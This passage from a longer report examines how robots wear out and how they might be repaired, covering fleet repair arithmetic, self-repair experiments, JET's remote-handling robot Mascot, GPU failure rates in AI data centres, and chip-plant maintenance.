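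Cables and metal brackets fail through fatigue. Each bend slightly lengthens tiny cracks, until the metal breaks. The outside of a wire of thickness d, bent around a curve of radius R, stretches by a fraction d/2R, and the wire survives many more bends when this fraction is smaller. In a metal whose life is inversely proportional to the fifth power of the stretch, halving the stretch allows 32 times as many bends. Engineers therefore make cables from many thin strands and route them around wide curves, but a robot's wrist or finger has little room for a wide curve.

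Reflex's target of 20 million bends would last some joints much longer than others. Figure estimates that its robots took 1.2 million steps in 1,250 hours at BMW, which means each knee bent about 480 times an hour. At that rate, 20 million bends would take nearly five years of non-stop work. An elbow that bends every two seconds would reach 20 million in 15 months.

Batteries limit robots because they store little energy for their weight and lose capacity with every charge. A good lithium-ion cell stores about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour per kilogram, while body fat stores around 10. Walker S2, a humanoid from the Chinese company UBTECH, runs for about two hours per battery when walking and four when standing, according to *UBTech unveils ‘world’s first’ humanoid robot to autonomously swap its own battery* (Edwards, 2025). Even standing still therefore uses about half as much power as walking.

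Human bodies wear out by similar processes, but they repair themselves while in use. Bone develops fatigue cracks, and cells replace the damaged bone, renewing roughly a tenth of the skeleton each year. Lee tells Cotra that people do not know how to manufacture anything that heals like a cut finger. *Self-Concern Across Scales* distinguishes organisms, which continuously produce their own parts, from self-copying robots, which so far only assemble parts that someone has supplied. But a technician can replace a robot's whole arm, while people's tooth enamel and cartilage barely heal, and most people have to live with the wear.

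### How many repairs a fleet needs

Engineers use availability, the share of time that a machine is able to work, to combine how often it fails with how long repairs take:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

MTBF is the mean time between failures. MTTR is the mean time to repair, which here includes waiting for a technician and parts. Engineers estimate the average time to a failure by dividing the total operating hours by the number of failures. IBM's *What Is MTTF?* gives the example of 50 software containers that run for a total of 200 hours. Five of them fail, so the average is 40 hours.

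No humanoid maker has disclosed its robots' mean time between failures (MTBF), according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*. Agility says its Digit robots have worked for more than 65,000 hours at nine customer sites, Humanoid.guide's *Humanoid deployments in 2026 favor Figure and Agility* reports. Calculating the MTBF would also require the number of failures. With 65 failures it would be about 1,000 hours, and with 650 it would be about 100.

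Figure's 200-hour package-sorting run had no hardware problems, which gives a rough lower bound on the robots' mean time between failures (MTBF). If they failed at random with an MTBF of 67 hours, the chance of a run without failures would be only 5 per cent, so the true figure is probably higher. But the run is too short to distinguish an MTBF of 1,000 hours from one of 10,000.

Suppose, then, that a company runs 1,000 humanoids around the clock. Each fails on average after 200 hours of work and is out of use for 8 hours, 4 of which are hands-on repair. A robot goes through one cycle of work and repair every 208 hours, so the fleet needs

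1,000 × 24 / 208 ≈ 115 repairs a day

Availability is 96 per cent, but the repairs take about 460 hours of labour a day. If a technician does six hours of repair per shift, the company needs 77 technicians each day, which means employing nearly 130 to allow for weekends and holidays.

Robots could do this work instead. The share of their working time that they would have to spend on it is

g = L / (s × q × MTBF)

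where L is the hands-on time a person would need, s is the robot's speed compared with a person's, and q is the share of its repair attempts that succeed. Robots as good as human technicians would spend 2 per cent of their time on repairs. But a robot that is five times slower and succeeds half the time, roughly like Physical Intelligence's robots on Holson's chores, does a tenth as much repair work as a person. The last column of the table uses this figure.

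| MTBF | Availability with human technicians | Repairs a day | Technicians needed each day | Share of robots' time spent on repair, at human skill | The same, at a tenth of human output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 hours | 71% | 857 | 571 | 20% | 200% |
| 200 hours | 96% | 115 | 77 | 2% | 20% |
| 2,000 hours | 99.6% | 12 | 8 | 0.2% | 2% |

A fleet can keep up with its own repairs only if g is below 100 per cent, and it is useful only if g is far below that. With an MTBF of 200 hours and poor repair skills, robots would spend a fifth of their time on repairs and broken robots would wait longer, leaving only about 660 of the 1,000 doing other work at any time. This would be wasteful but sustainable. With an MTBF of 20 hours, every hour of work would create two hours of repairs, and the fleet would soon stop.

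Even a moderate shortfall in repair time is serious, because each broken robot leaves one fewer to do repairs. If the robots in the 200-hour case needed to spend 20 per cent of their time on repairs but spent only 10 per cent, the number of working robots would halve about every 12 days.

Faults that robots cannot repair at all matter more than slow repairs. At 115 failures a day, if robots cannot repair 1 per cent of them, the fleet loses about one robot a day and shrinks by half in 20 months. If they cannot repair 10 per cent, it shrinks by half in two months. Somebody then has to build new robots. Repairs also use up parts, and at one part per repair the fleet would need 42,000 a year.

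Lee told Cotra that a robot would not be economically viable if an elbow motor wore out every week and the robot had to go back to the factory. A week is 168 hours, close to the 200-hour case, and a fleet could cope with that if it could replace the motors on site. The trip to the factory is the bigger problem, because if it took two weeks, availability would fall to 33 per cent. Lee accepts that an AI that needed only a thousand humanoids could get by with ones that broke down weekly, by constantly repairing or replacing them, but he thinks it would need far more.

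### Changing a battery

The easiest kind of self-maintenance is charging, which many robots already do. Walker S2 can also change its own battery. When one of its two packs runs low, it goes to a station, puts the used pack in a charging slot and fits a fresh one, while the other pack keeps it powered. UBTECH says this takes no more than three minutes, so a robot that swapped once every two hours would lose about 2 per cent of its time. The robot can choose between swapping and charging according to how urgent its work is.

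The task is easy partly because UBTECH designed the battery, robot and station together, so the packs are all alike and always in the same place. The robot does not replace worn-out packs with new ones from outside the station. If it walked around the clock, it would use about 4,400 charges a year, so packs that lasted 1,500 charges each would wear out at a rate of about three a year.

Changing tools is a similar problem. *Designing and Validating a Self-Aligning Tool Changer for Modular Reconfigurable Manipulation Robots* (2026) describes a spider-shaped robot that keeps spare tools in a rotating holder on its back. Its body shifts as it moves, so the arm rarely lines up exactly with a tool. The connector is shaped to guide the two halves together, so the robot needs less precision.

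### Finding the fault

Robots can easily detect some faults because they already measure their joint positions, currents and temperatures. Finding the cause is often much harder. A Digit robot could detect that its leg had failed, but the leg tested normally once the robot stood up, and people had to trace the fault to a flexing circuit board.

An earlier robot had trouble with a much simpler fault, a loose screw. Ackerman's *Japanese Researchers Teaching Robots to Repair Themselves* reports that in 2019 researchers at the University of Tokyo taught a PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, to tighten screws on its own body. The PR2 could detect that its posture did not match its digital model, which suggested that something was loose. But it could not identify which screw, according to an account quoted by Boing Boing (2019), so it had to check its screws from time to time or wait for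 a person to point at the loose one. It also could not easily reach every part of itself, which is a good reason for robots to repair each other.

A prototype in *Exploring home robot capabilities by medium fidelity prototyping* (2017) both detected and repaired a fault, though a trivial one. The robot wandered around until it found a mirror, identified a missing letter in the word "Robot" on its sign, and wrote the letter in with a marker pen.

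Current AI models could probably diagnose far more than these robots did, since they can read manuals and reason about test results. Some researchers leave the physical repair to human labour, directed by the AI. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) uses "self-repairing" for a robot that asks for a repair and talks a person through it. In the test, described in *Toward User-Mediated Self-Repair in Ubiquitous Robots Through Goal-Oriented Agentic AI* (2026), an animated robot face guided participants through a puzzle with ten numbered wires, where the right connections depended on the colour of a sticker.

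### Working around damage

A robot that cannot repair a fault may still be able to work despite it. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body. It made a few movements, measured how it tilted, and built several models that could explain the measurements. It chose its next movement to test where the models' predictions differed. When the researchers shortened one of its legs, it corrected its model and used it to find a new way to walk. *Automated shapeshifting for function recovery in damaged robots* (2019) points out that such a robot can simulate movements in its model and reject dangerous ones before trying them.

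Antoine Cully and colleagues made this much faster in 2015 by using a simulation to find thousands of gaits for a six-legged robot in advance. They stored a prediction of how well each gait would work. After an injury, the robot tried the gait with the best prediction. If it worked badly, the robot lowered its predictions for similar gaits and tried a different kind. It usually took less than two minutes to find a gait that worked.

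Newer systems learn from richer data. Popular Science's *Like babies and dancers, this robot learns from studying itself* describes a robot arm at Columbia University that learned a model of its body by watching video of itself, and could use the model to adapt to damage. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) presents a soft robotic wrist that adapts within seconds. People still make the repairs, and the wrist's software treats a repair like damage because a mended soft part rarely behaves like a new one.

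Modular robots, which consist of several similar units, can also share resources. Adding units normally gives a robot more ways to fail, but researchers at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, reversed this trend in a robot made of four triangular modules. *Resource-sharing boosts robotic resilience* reports that they cut off power, sensing and wireless communication in the central module. Its neighbours supplied all three, and the robot walked to a barrier and squeezed underneath. Sharing only one or two of these resources did not reverse the trend. The test did not include a broken motor, which electricity from a neighbour would not fix.

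Modular robots from Harbin Institute of Technology in China cope with failed joints by changing shape. They calculate which arrangement of their modules would leave them most capable, then rearrange themselves without spare parts. *HIT team makes new leap in self-repair of space modular robots* (2026) reports that this raised the upper limit of fault tolerance sevenfold in extreme scenarios with several failures, compared with a fixed-shape robot that relied on extra joints.

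These methods let a robot work longer between repairs, which can be very valuable on a spacecraft. But they don't fix the broken parts, and each new fault leaves the robot with fewer ways to compensate.

### Materials that heal

Self-healing materials can repair some damage. Some have chemical bonds that can break and re-form, often with the help of heat, so the same spot can heal many times. Others contain tiny capsules that burst when the material cracks, releasing a liquid that hardens, as KEYi Robot's *What Is a Self-Repairing Robot?* explains. Each capsule works only once. Researchers have applied self-healing to heat-responsive grippers and to tendon modules that contain liquid metal, according to Dam's *How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient* (2026).

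The most obvious use for self-healing materials is in soft skins and finger pads, which wear quickly and are cheap to make from rubber-like materials. Large or repeated damage is still difficult to heal. A healing skin also would not fix a worn gear or a burnt-out winding inside the arm, so it would remove the need for some repairs but not for most of the expensive ones.

### Robot Metabolism

Replacing a broken part with a working one is a more general solution. A Columbia University team that included Lipson built robots around this idea. *Robot metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2025, Science Advances) defines robot metabolism by two rules. The robot must grow using only its own abilities or with help from robots made of the same components. It may receive only energy and material, and the material must be robots or robot parts.

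The parts are bars called Truss Links. Each weighs 280 grams, can extend from 28 to 43 centimetres, and contains motors, a battery and a small computer. A freely turning magnet at each end lets bars join at many angles, and a bar detaches by pulling its magnet back inside. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards, but three joined in a triangle can steer.

In the main experiment, six loose bars became a three-dimensional robot. Three bars formed a triangle and the other three formed a star, and the two shapes joined into a flat diamond with a tail. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against an obstacle and folded itself into a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces. The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick.

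In Wyder and colleagues' measurements, the robot moved 66.5 per cent faster down a 10-degree slope with the stick, at about 18 centimetres a minute instead of 11. It was faster because each step took 16 seconds instead of 36, although each step covered about 26 per cent less ground. The robot was also much less consistent with the stick, and the researchers left out stretches in which a robot got stuck.

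Two further experiments dealt with damage. In one, robots fell off a 30-centimetre ledge and broke apart at the magnets. Some reassembled, but other attempts failed when bars rolled away. In the other, the tetrahedron replaced a "dead" walking stick. It first attached to a spare bar. The dead bar then detached and rolled down the slope, and the robot toppled over twice to get into position to pick up the spare. It was walking with the new stick after a little over six minutes.

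The dead bar was a fairly easy failure to deal with because the bar could detach itself. The bars are programmed to contract and release their magnets when the battery runs low, but this takes working motors and enough charge, so a bar with a jammed motor might stay attached. Most of the faults in Digit, the G1 and Figure 02 would not have produced a part that could detach itself.

The robots could also help each other. A tetrahedron on a raised platform reached down through a slot and lifted a flat group of bars, which then closed into a second tetrahedron. Finding a suitable set-up took 61 trials, and the final version worked three times in ten. Causes of failure included operator mistakes, low batteries and poor Wi-Fi.

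People supplied almost everything except the physical movement. They controlled the bars from a keyboard in every physical experiment, sometimes by starting programmed sequences. They made the bars, which cost more than $200 each in materials. They also built the slopes, ledge and obstacle, which they kept adjusting during 37 attempts to fold the first tetrahedron. It formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

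Wyder and colleagues argue that the bars could "grow" on their own even if they moved at random, given enough time. Their evidence is weak. Of 2,000 simulated 20-minute runs with random commands, 44.3 per cent produced the flat diamond and none produced a tetrahedron. If each run had even a 0.15 per cent chance of producing a tetrahedron, at least one would probably have formed. The average wait would therefore probably be more than 220 hours, if a tetrahedron ever formed at all. A learned policy would be a far better way to replace the operator, and the researchers plan to train one.

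The experiment still shows that one simple machine can take in a spare part and shed an old one without a separate repair machine. But it leaves out the hardest part of ordinary repair, because all the parts are identical and there are no screws, cables or covers.

### Repairing a commercial humanoid

A humanoid robot contains many different parts, packed tightly together. Unitree has put some effort into making its robots repairable, but a technician still has to work through hundreds of screws, glued connectors and cramped cables, and lacks manuals and spare parts. Replacing one motor is therefore a long job, and a robot attempting it would probably fail at some step unless it could correct its mistakes.

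As of December 2026, no robot seems to have repaired a commercial humanoid without human help. Walker S2 changes its own battery, but that is routine servicing. The PR2 tightened its own screws, but it was a research robot on wheels and sometimes needed a person to find the loose screw.

People do the repairs instead. In September 2026 a Japanese company presented a "robot ambulance", a van that brings engineers, repair equipment and replacement humanoids to a breakdown (Euronews, *Japanese company unveils 'robot ambulance' for on-site humanoid repairs*, 2026; see also James, *Japanese company develops a humanoid robot 'ambulance' for on-the-spot repairs*, 2026). Bringing a replacement is sensible because the customer doesn't have to wait for the repair. If a robot fails every 200 hours on average and a replacement takes over within an hour, the customer has a working machine 99.5 per cent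 of the time, however long the repair takes.

Robots have done some of the individual repair steps on other equipment. *Maintenance automation* (2025) reports that a robot exchanged a valve in a laboratory. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (2026) describes two robot arms that take apart industrial electronics, with one holding the device steady while the other removes the screws. Robots could use these skills to repair other robots, especially if the broken robot is on a bench with its power off.

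Makers can also design robots that are easier to repair. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unit-Assembly Module Design Enabling Easy Disassembly and Automatic Assembly for Recyclable Robots*, built a robot from units that come apart easily. A simple arm with a camera could assemble a representative set of the joints between them, but it has not yet assembled all nine units. Boston Dynamics' replaceable motor blocks also make repair easier, although the company intends them for human technicians.

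A whole forearm would be a good first part for robots to replace on each other. The forearm failed more often than any other part of Figure 02, and a maker could design it to attach with one latch and one plug. The repaired robot would then need to recalibrate because the new forearm would differ slightly from the old one. The methods for adapting to damage should help with that. Somebody would still need to open the broken forearm and replace the circuit board or motor inside.

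## Robots as repair crews: a fusion reactor, data centres and chip plants

Since 1998, robots steered by people have been repairing the Joint European Torus (JET), an experimental fusion reactor at Culham in Oxfordshire that is far more awkward to work on than a humanoid robot. JET heated hydrogen in a ring-shaped metal vessel until some of the nuclei fused. In late 1997 its physicists ran it on deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and the reactions left the inside of the vessel radioactive. A few months later they needed to replace the divertor, a tiled channel along the bottom of the ring that helps to keep impurities out of the hot gas. Anyone who climbed in to do the work would have reached JET's annual radiation limit within two hours.

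### Mascot at work inside JET

The engineers sent in a robot called Mascot instead, as Rolfe describes in *Teleoperation in use at the Joint European Torus* (1999). Mascot has two arms with grippers and is mounted on the end of a jointed boom, which was then 10 metres long and enters the vessel through a port 40 centimetres wide. An operator in the control room moves a matching pair of arms, and Mascot copies the movements. When a gripper meets resistance, the control arms push back, so the operator can feel when a bolt has gone in crooked. Most people who steer humanoids don't have this feedback. The boom replays paths that engineers have recorded. It cannot sense its surroundings, according to Nuclear Engineering International, so a person has to start and watch every move.

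Over 15 weeks in 1998, Mascot undid 480 bolts, removed 144 divertor modules and installed 192 new ones. The modules weighed about 35 kilograms each and had delicate tiles, with gaps as small as 1.4 millimetres between neighbouring tiles. Loving and Rolfe explain in *Remote Maintenance of an Operational Fusion Experiment* (2001) that the boom was not precise enough for this, so the engineers built the precision into the parts and tools. Mascot carried each module in a handling tool. When it fitted a module between two others, their tools were still attached, and rollers on the middle tool ran down slots in the outer two so that the modules could not collide. Other guides led a long key to bolts that Mascot's cameras could barely see.

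Rolfe's team timed every task. Mascot installed 0.55 divertor modules an hour, while one manual team had installed 0.38 modules of the previous type an hour. Mascot was much slower than a manual team at installing ordinary wall tiles, fitting 2.1 an hour compared with 5. Two manual teams usually worked at once, so people would have installed tiles nearly five times as fast as Mascot.

Ten tasks came up only after the work had started. A small copper waveguide, a pipe that carries radio waves, was stuck and trapped one of the modules. Within three days the engineers had prepared two levers, an inspection scope, a lamp and a pair of electric shears. Through the scope they saw that a bent bracket was straining the waveguide. Mascot levered it aside, undid the bolt and pulled it out. Later, dust covered two quartz windows almost two metres below the divertor, reachable only through a slot 12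 millimetres wide. The engineers designed a vacuum nozzle 2.5 metres long, and Mascot cleaned both windows in one shift.

The robot equipment had about seven faults a week, but only two caused real delays. In one, a broken wire left a camera arm stuck where it kept the boom from leaving the vessel, and Mascot pushed the arm back into place. JET has since acquired a second Mascot, and World Nuclear News' *Twin robots practice rescuing each other in fusion machine* reports that the two were practising how to rescue each other in 2022. By then Mascot had more than 900 special tools.

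### The people behind Mascot

Preparing for the 1998 job took about 360 person-years, according to *Operational Experience Feedback in JET Remote Handling* (David, Loving and colleagues, 2004). Building the first versions of the equipment took 120 person-years and making it reliable took 140. The other 100 went into preparing the operation, including rehearsals in a full-size copy of the vessel. Much of this work only had to be done once, since JET kept using the equipment and had passed 21,500 hours of remote work inside the vessel by 2013.

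Remote handling also took a lot of labour. Collins, Wilkinson and Thomas (2013), in *Remote Handling Operator Training at JET*, report that each shift needed five operators, and that JET trained between 19 and 25 people for a campaign. A trainee could operate Mascot under supervision after a few weeks. Reaching the standard for the hardest tasks took up to two years, and only about one in three trainees reached it, even though JET had tested them for aptitude before hiring them.

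JET's largest refit, from 2009 to 2011, replaced the whole inner wall. *JET ITER-Like Wall* (Matthews, Beurskens and colleagues, 2011) reports 280 new tools and 2,880 items that the robots carried in, made up of more than 85,000 parts. Nuclear Engineering International reports that four teams of five operators worked in shifts, supported by about 25 other staff, and that fitting one tile typically took 12 to 65 minutes.

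Matthews and colleagues mention that people made three short visits inside the reactor during the refit, for tasks that the robots could not do. *Upgrades make JET’s Remote Handling capabilities one of the most advanced* (2024), by Culham's operator, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, is therefore not quite right that nobody had been able to enter the reactor for over 30 years. Throughout the refit, people in pressurised suits also worked in an enclosure just outside the vessel, where they filled the drawers from which Mascot took its tools and tiles.

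JET is very good evidence that a robot body with two arms, grippers and a sense of force can do intricate maintenance, including unplanned repairs, if it has the right tools. This makes it hard to argue that robots must match the human hand before they can maintain complicated machines.

It is much weaker evidence about independence from human labour. The robots at JET protected people from radiation but increased the work, since a single Mascot kept five people busy in the control room. Those people also supplied the skill. Today's AI models could probably take over much of the engineers' part, such as writing the 390 procedures for the 1998 job or designing a nozzle. Mascot's operator would be harder to replace, because that job requires working by feel on parts in an unexpected condition. No AI has taken over either job at JET. The reactor closed at the end of 2023, and operators are now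 using Mascot to help take it apart. Scott reports in *Refreshed priorities for JET Decommissioning and Repurposing (JDR)* that they removed 66 samples in the first two years and that about 3,000 tiles and components are still to come.

### How often AI hardware fails

A data centre is a much easier place for a robot to work. The floors are flat, the racks are nearly identical and a technician can walk in if something goes wrong. But there is far more to repair, especially where companies train large AI models.

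These models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Meta used up to 16,384 of them to train Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day, and attributes about 78 per cent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. Only three interruptions needed significant manual intervention, which almost certainly means help restarting the training, not repairing hardware. Software can move the work from a faulty server to a spare one in minutes, but somebody still has to repair the faulty server.

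Failures are so frequent because there are so many parts. If each of N parts lasts on average for a time T and they fail at random, the average wait for the next failure is T / N. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate for the links between GPUs and the network. Even if each link lasted five years on average, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose one in

5 × 8,760 hours / 100,000 ≈ 0.44 hours

or about 26 minutes.

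Meta has since published figures for larger clusters in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026). On about 32,000 GPUs, training stopped 2.3 times a day per 1,000 servers. Hardware again caused 78 per cent of the interruptions, and the most common cause was the memory attached to the GPUs. For 100,000 GPUs, the paper gives one failure every 18 minutes. At the smaller cluster's rate, with eight GPUs to a server, there would be one every 50 minutes, so failures seem to grow faster than the cluster does. A full restart took up to 10 minutes, which left 8 minutes in every 18 for training. Meta now restarts only the group of servers that contains the fault, which raises the share of time spent training from 44 to 80 per cent.

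Many failures need no physical repair. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study by the Korean company Lablup, lists 17 failures in 55 days in a cluster of 63 servers containing 504 GPUs. Three of the servers were spares. Ten of the failures were of kinds that operators normally clear by resetting a chip, rebooting the server or restarting the program. If each of the other seven had permanently disabled a server, the three spares would have lasted just over three weeks.

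Outside firms often do the harder repairs away from the data centre, so a robot that swapped servers perfectly would still depend on them. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), IBM reported hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month in its AI clusters, and many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that repair times in another cluster, with about 2,000 AI chips, depended mainly on when outside firms could service the chips.

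The on-site work would not take many robots. One failure every 18 minutes is 80 a day, of which about 62 would be hardware faults. If a reset clears half of those and each of the others takes a technician an hour, the cluster needs about 31 hours of repair a day, which is the work of five technicians. Robots with a tenth of a person's output would need 310 hours, so 13 could do it working around the clock, or perhaps 20 if they had to stop to charge. This estimate leaves out the cooling and power equipment, and faults that never interrupt training. Still, a data centre with billions of dollars' worth of chips could easily afford a few dozen slow robots, as long as they did not break anything.

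### What robots do in data centres now

Robots already do a few of these jobs on a trial basis. In August 2026, WIRED described Meta's experiments after speaking to current and former staff. At Altoona, Iowa, two Watney robots have been learning to handle cables under human supervision since June 2025. Meta is also testing an arm that turns servers off and on, and machines at its campus in New Albany, Ohio, are practising reseating components, which means pulling a part out and pushing it back in to restore the contact. TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026) also includes cutting the power to equipment among the tasks.

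The only one of these robots in regular use seems to be the simplest. It resembles a finger and presses the power button of a small computer when someone triggers it remotely, according to Bai's *Meta prova i robot nei data center* (2026). Meta also has self-driving machines that move heavy racks, and a wheeled robot that reads barcodes. Staff also use the barcode robot to inspect faults, but its camera produces only grey images and cannot tell a green light from a red one, according to Assodigitale's *Meta testa robot per automatizzare le attività nei suoi data center* (2026). A person still has to check some faults on site. A colour camera would solve that problem cheaply.

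The robots in the newer trials are slower than technicians. They have trouble with cables on the floor, and people have to open doors for them and guide them between buildings, tbreak reports. One technician guessed that a robot that could swap cables might take over up to 80 per cent of some people's work. TechRadar's *Meta is testing robot arms inside data centers* quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that the industry needs more workers, not fewer. Both could be right while companies are building data centres this quickly. Meta has not published a success rate for any of the trials, so the 80 per cent figure is only a guess about what would happen if they went well.

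According to Microsoft, many network faults involve a transceiver, a small plug-in device that converts electrical signals into light for a glass fibre. To replace one, a robot has to reach through other cables. Touching those cables can make their connections drop data, and vibration alone can disturb nearby equipment. Datatechvibe's *Microsoft Research Details Early-Stage Modular Robotics For Data Centres* reports that Microsoft calls these knock-on faults "cascading failures". Technicians cause them too, so a careful robot might do better.

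Microsoft has tested a pair of robot arms on this job, with one clearing the cables away while the other plugs the transceiver into the port. It has also built a machine that separates a transceiver from its fibre, inspects both for dirt, cleans them and reconnects them. Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft Research details early stage modular robotics for data centers* describes the cleaning machine and an earlier transceiver robot as prototypes. Technicians rarely touch data-centre hardware before it fails, partly because they fear disturbing nearby equipment. Microsoft, whose stated goal is "self-maintaining datacenters", hopes that gentler robots could service hardware earlier and prevent some failures.

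### Leaving failures unrepaired

Microsoft has also tried doing no repairs at all. In 2018 it sank a sealed steel cylinder full of servers off the Orkney islands in Scotland, and in 2020 it raised it. By the company's later count, 6 of the 855 servers had failed, compared with 8 of 135 in a similar group on land. The researchers suspected that the underwater servers lasted longer because the cylinder held dry nitrogen, which is less corrosive than ordinary air, and because nobody was there to bump into them. Microsoft confirmed in 2024 that it no longer had any underwater data centres.

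If a share f of the working servers fails each year and nobody replaces them, the capacity left after t years is

C = C₀ × (1 − f)ᵗ

where C₀ is the capacity at the start. The table applies this to several failure rates. The lowest two are Microsoft's results spread over two years, and the highest two are IBM's monthly rates, treated as if each failure removed a whole server for good.

| Failure rate | Left after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | Time until half is gone |
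|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35% a year (Microsoft, underwater) | 99.6% | 99% | 98% | about 200 years |
| 3% a year (Microsoft, on land) | 97% | 91% | 86% | 23 years |
| 10% a year | 90% | 73% | 59% | 6.6 years |
| 2% a month (IBM, low) | 78% | 48% | 30% | 2.9 years |
| 5% a month (IBM, high) | 54% | 16% | 5% | 1.1 years |

The 200-year figure is unrealistic because the failure rate would rise sharply as the servers wore out. The IBM rows are too pessimistic because some of those servers would have recovered after a reset. Microsoft's cylinder held ordinary servers, and AI servers run hotter and have more parts that can fail. Even so, the difference between the rows is large enough to determine whether a sealed data centre makes sense. Failures in shared equipment could matter even more. One failed pump or network switch can disable hundreds of healthy servers, so a sealed data centre would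 need spare pumps and switches that software could turn on.

A company that plans to replace its chips after five years anyway may be able to afford to leave failed ones unrepaired. If 10 per cent of the working chips fail each year, average capacity over the five years is 78 per cent of the original, so the company would have to install about 29 per cent more servers to get the same amount of computing. If 2 per cent fail each month, it would need 73 per cent more, which would usually cost far more than hiring technicians.

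Data centres in orbit would have to run without technicians on site. Supporters point to the constant sunlight, which would power the chips without a grid. Google announced in November 2025 that it planned to launch two prototype satellites with its AI chips by early 2027. In the same month, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite with a single NVIDIA GPU. Google also fired protons at its chips to imitate radiation in space. The memory was the most sensitive part, but it began to malfunction only after nearly three times the dose that Google expects over five years. That is encouraging, although memory already causes the most interruptions at Meta, where space radiation is not much of a problem.

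Sealed and orbital data centres could run for years without a visit, so they would keep AI systems going for longer if people stopped working. But they would only postpone the need for labour, because hardware that is never repaired eventually has to be replaced, and each replacement needs new chips and, in orbit, a rocket.

### Chip plants

The factories that make those chips look more automated than almost any other workplace. Vehicles on overhead rails carry silicon wafers between machines in sealed boxes, and a robot inside each machine unloads the wafers. A wafer can go through hundreds of steps without anybody touching it. People shed dust, which ruins chips, so manufacturers have had a strong reason to keep them away from the wafers.

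Maintaining the machines still requires technicians. An etching machine, for example, uses an electrically charged gas to cut patterns into the wafer. The gas also wears away parts of the chamber and leaves deposits on its walls. Technicians regularly have to open the chamber, clean it, replace the worn parts and seal it so tightly that it holds a vacuum. They then run test wafers before production can resume.

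In December 2024 the American equipment maker Lam Research announced Dextro, a robot arm on a mobile base that does some of this work on certain etching machines. It installs replacements for worn parts, tightens the bolts that seal the chamber, and cleans deposits off the lower walls, which people need breathing equipment to do. Lam said that technicians tighten up to 5 per cent of the bolts incorrectly by hand, and that Dextro fits replaceable parts more than twice as accurately. These are good reasons to use it even where labour is cheap. But a technician or engineer operates Dextro, and it does a short list of repetitive jobs on machines that Lam designed.

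Lam has also reduced the need to open the chamber. In 2019 it announced that an etching machine had run for a year without maintenance, partly because it could automatically replace one kind of worn ring while the chamber stayed under vacuum. For parts that wear out predictably, automatic replacement of this kind may be more promising than a general repair robot. It does little for a failed power supply or a leak in an unexpected place.

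Samsung wanted to run its chip plants without people by 2030, according to press reports in 2023. As of December 2026, no manufacturer seems to have shown an advanced plant that runs without people, maintenance included. The most complicated machines in these plants are the lithography machines. Their Dutch maker, ASML, stations its own engineers near customers to maintain them, and some of what those engineers know is not in any manual.

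### Designing machines that robots can repair

All of these repairs are easier when the robot replaces a whole module and leaves the broken part for later. According to Nuclear Engineering International, JET's designers mounted several tiles on one carrier so that Mascot could exchange them together, and the tiles lined up automatically when the carrier was in place. Data centres already work partly this way, since a technician can slide out a faulty server and put in another.

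The size of the module involves a trade-off. Swapping a whole server is much easier than replacing one GPU, but if the server holds eight GPUs, the swap also removes seven good ones. The data centre then needs more spares and, as with a robot's forearm, somebody still has to open the server and sort the good parts from the bad. This work can be done without time pressure, though, on a bench with good light, fixed clamps and room for two arms, where a robot has a better chance of succeeding than in a crowded rack.

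Connectors matter as much as modules. A connector for a robot should guide itself into place, latch with one movement and have no loose pieces. The offshore oil industry has used such connectors for decades, because robots steered from ships have to plug in cables on the sea floor. A better connector can also make a repair robot unnecessary. Microsoft is adopting optical connectors from 3M that widen the beam of light crossing the joint, so a speck of dirt blocks less of it. BTW Media's *Microsoft to deploy 3M optical connectors in Azure data centres* reports that these connectors need less cleaning and inspection. If they work well everywhere, Microsoft will have much less use for its fibre-cleaning robot.

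JET's designers expected that some parts would never need remote maintenance, and they were sometimes wrong. In 1999 Mascot had to take down a 75-kilogram metal section that was held to the top of the vessel by bolts, washers and loose spacers. A person can hold a washer in place with a spare finger, but for Mascot the engineers had to make one tool to carry the weight and others to keep the loose pieces from falling. The removal took 13 hours. Loving and Rolfe concluded that parts not designed for robots cost more and take much longer to prepare for. They also found that parts designed for robots were easier for people to handle, so a company could start using them before it had any robots.

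Tools for robots usually take up more room than tools for people, as David and colleagues point out, and old machines rarely have room to spare. Old machines also differ from their drawings. After Mascot had stripped JET's wall in 2010, a survey found parts that earlier teams had fitted by hand slightly out of position. The errors were often no more than 2 millimetres, but some gaps between tiles were smaller than that. Matthews and colleagues report several hundred misfits, and resolving them added four months to a planned twelve-month shutdown.

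How much this matters depends on how long equipment lasts. A data centre replaces most of its servers within several years, so by the early 2030s its owner could have racks designed for robots throughout. A power station may run for 40 years or more, and much of its pipework and wiring stays in place throughout, though its owner could fit robot-friendly pumps and valves when the old ones wore out. Until then, a repair robot would have to deal with whatever previous repair crews had left behind. Mascot never fully managed this at JET. In 1998, two of the new modules would not fit because of sheet metal that people had shaped by hand years before. Mascot carried the modules out of the vessel, and a person cut them down to size.

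## The self-replicating factory: NASA's 1980 design and what has been built since

Repair robots use up spare parts, and every machine eventually needs replacing. To run without human labour, machines would therefore have to make their own parts and copies of themselves. In 1980 a NASA team designed a factory for the Moon that would do this. NASA never built it, but the team's analysis is still a good way to judge the robot factories of 2026.

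### Von Neumann's machine

There is an old argument that no machine can copy itself. To build a copy, the machine needs a description of itself. The description is part of the machine, so it has to contain a description of the description, and so on without end.

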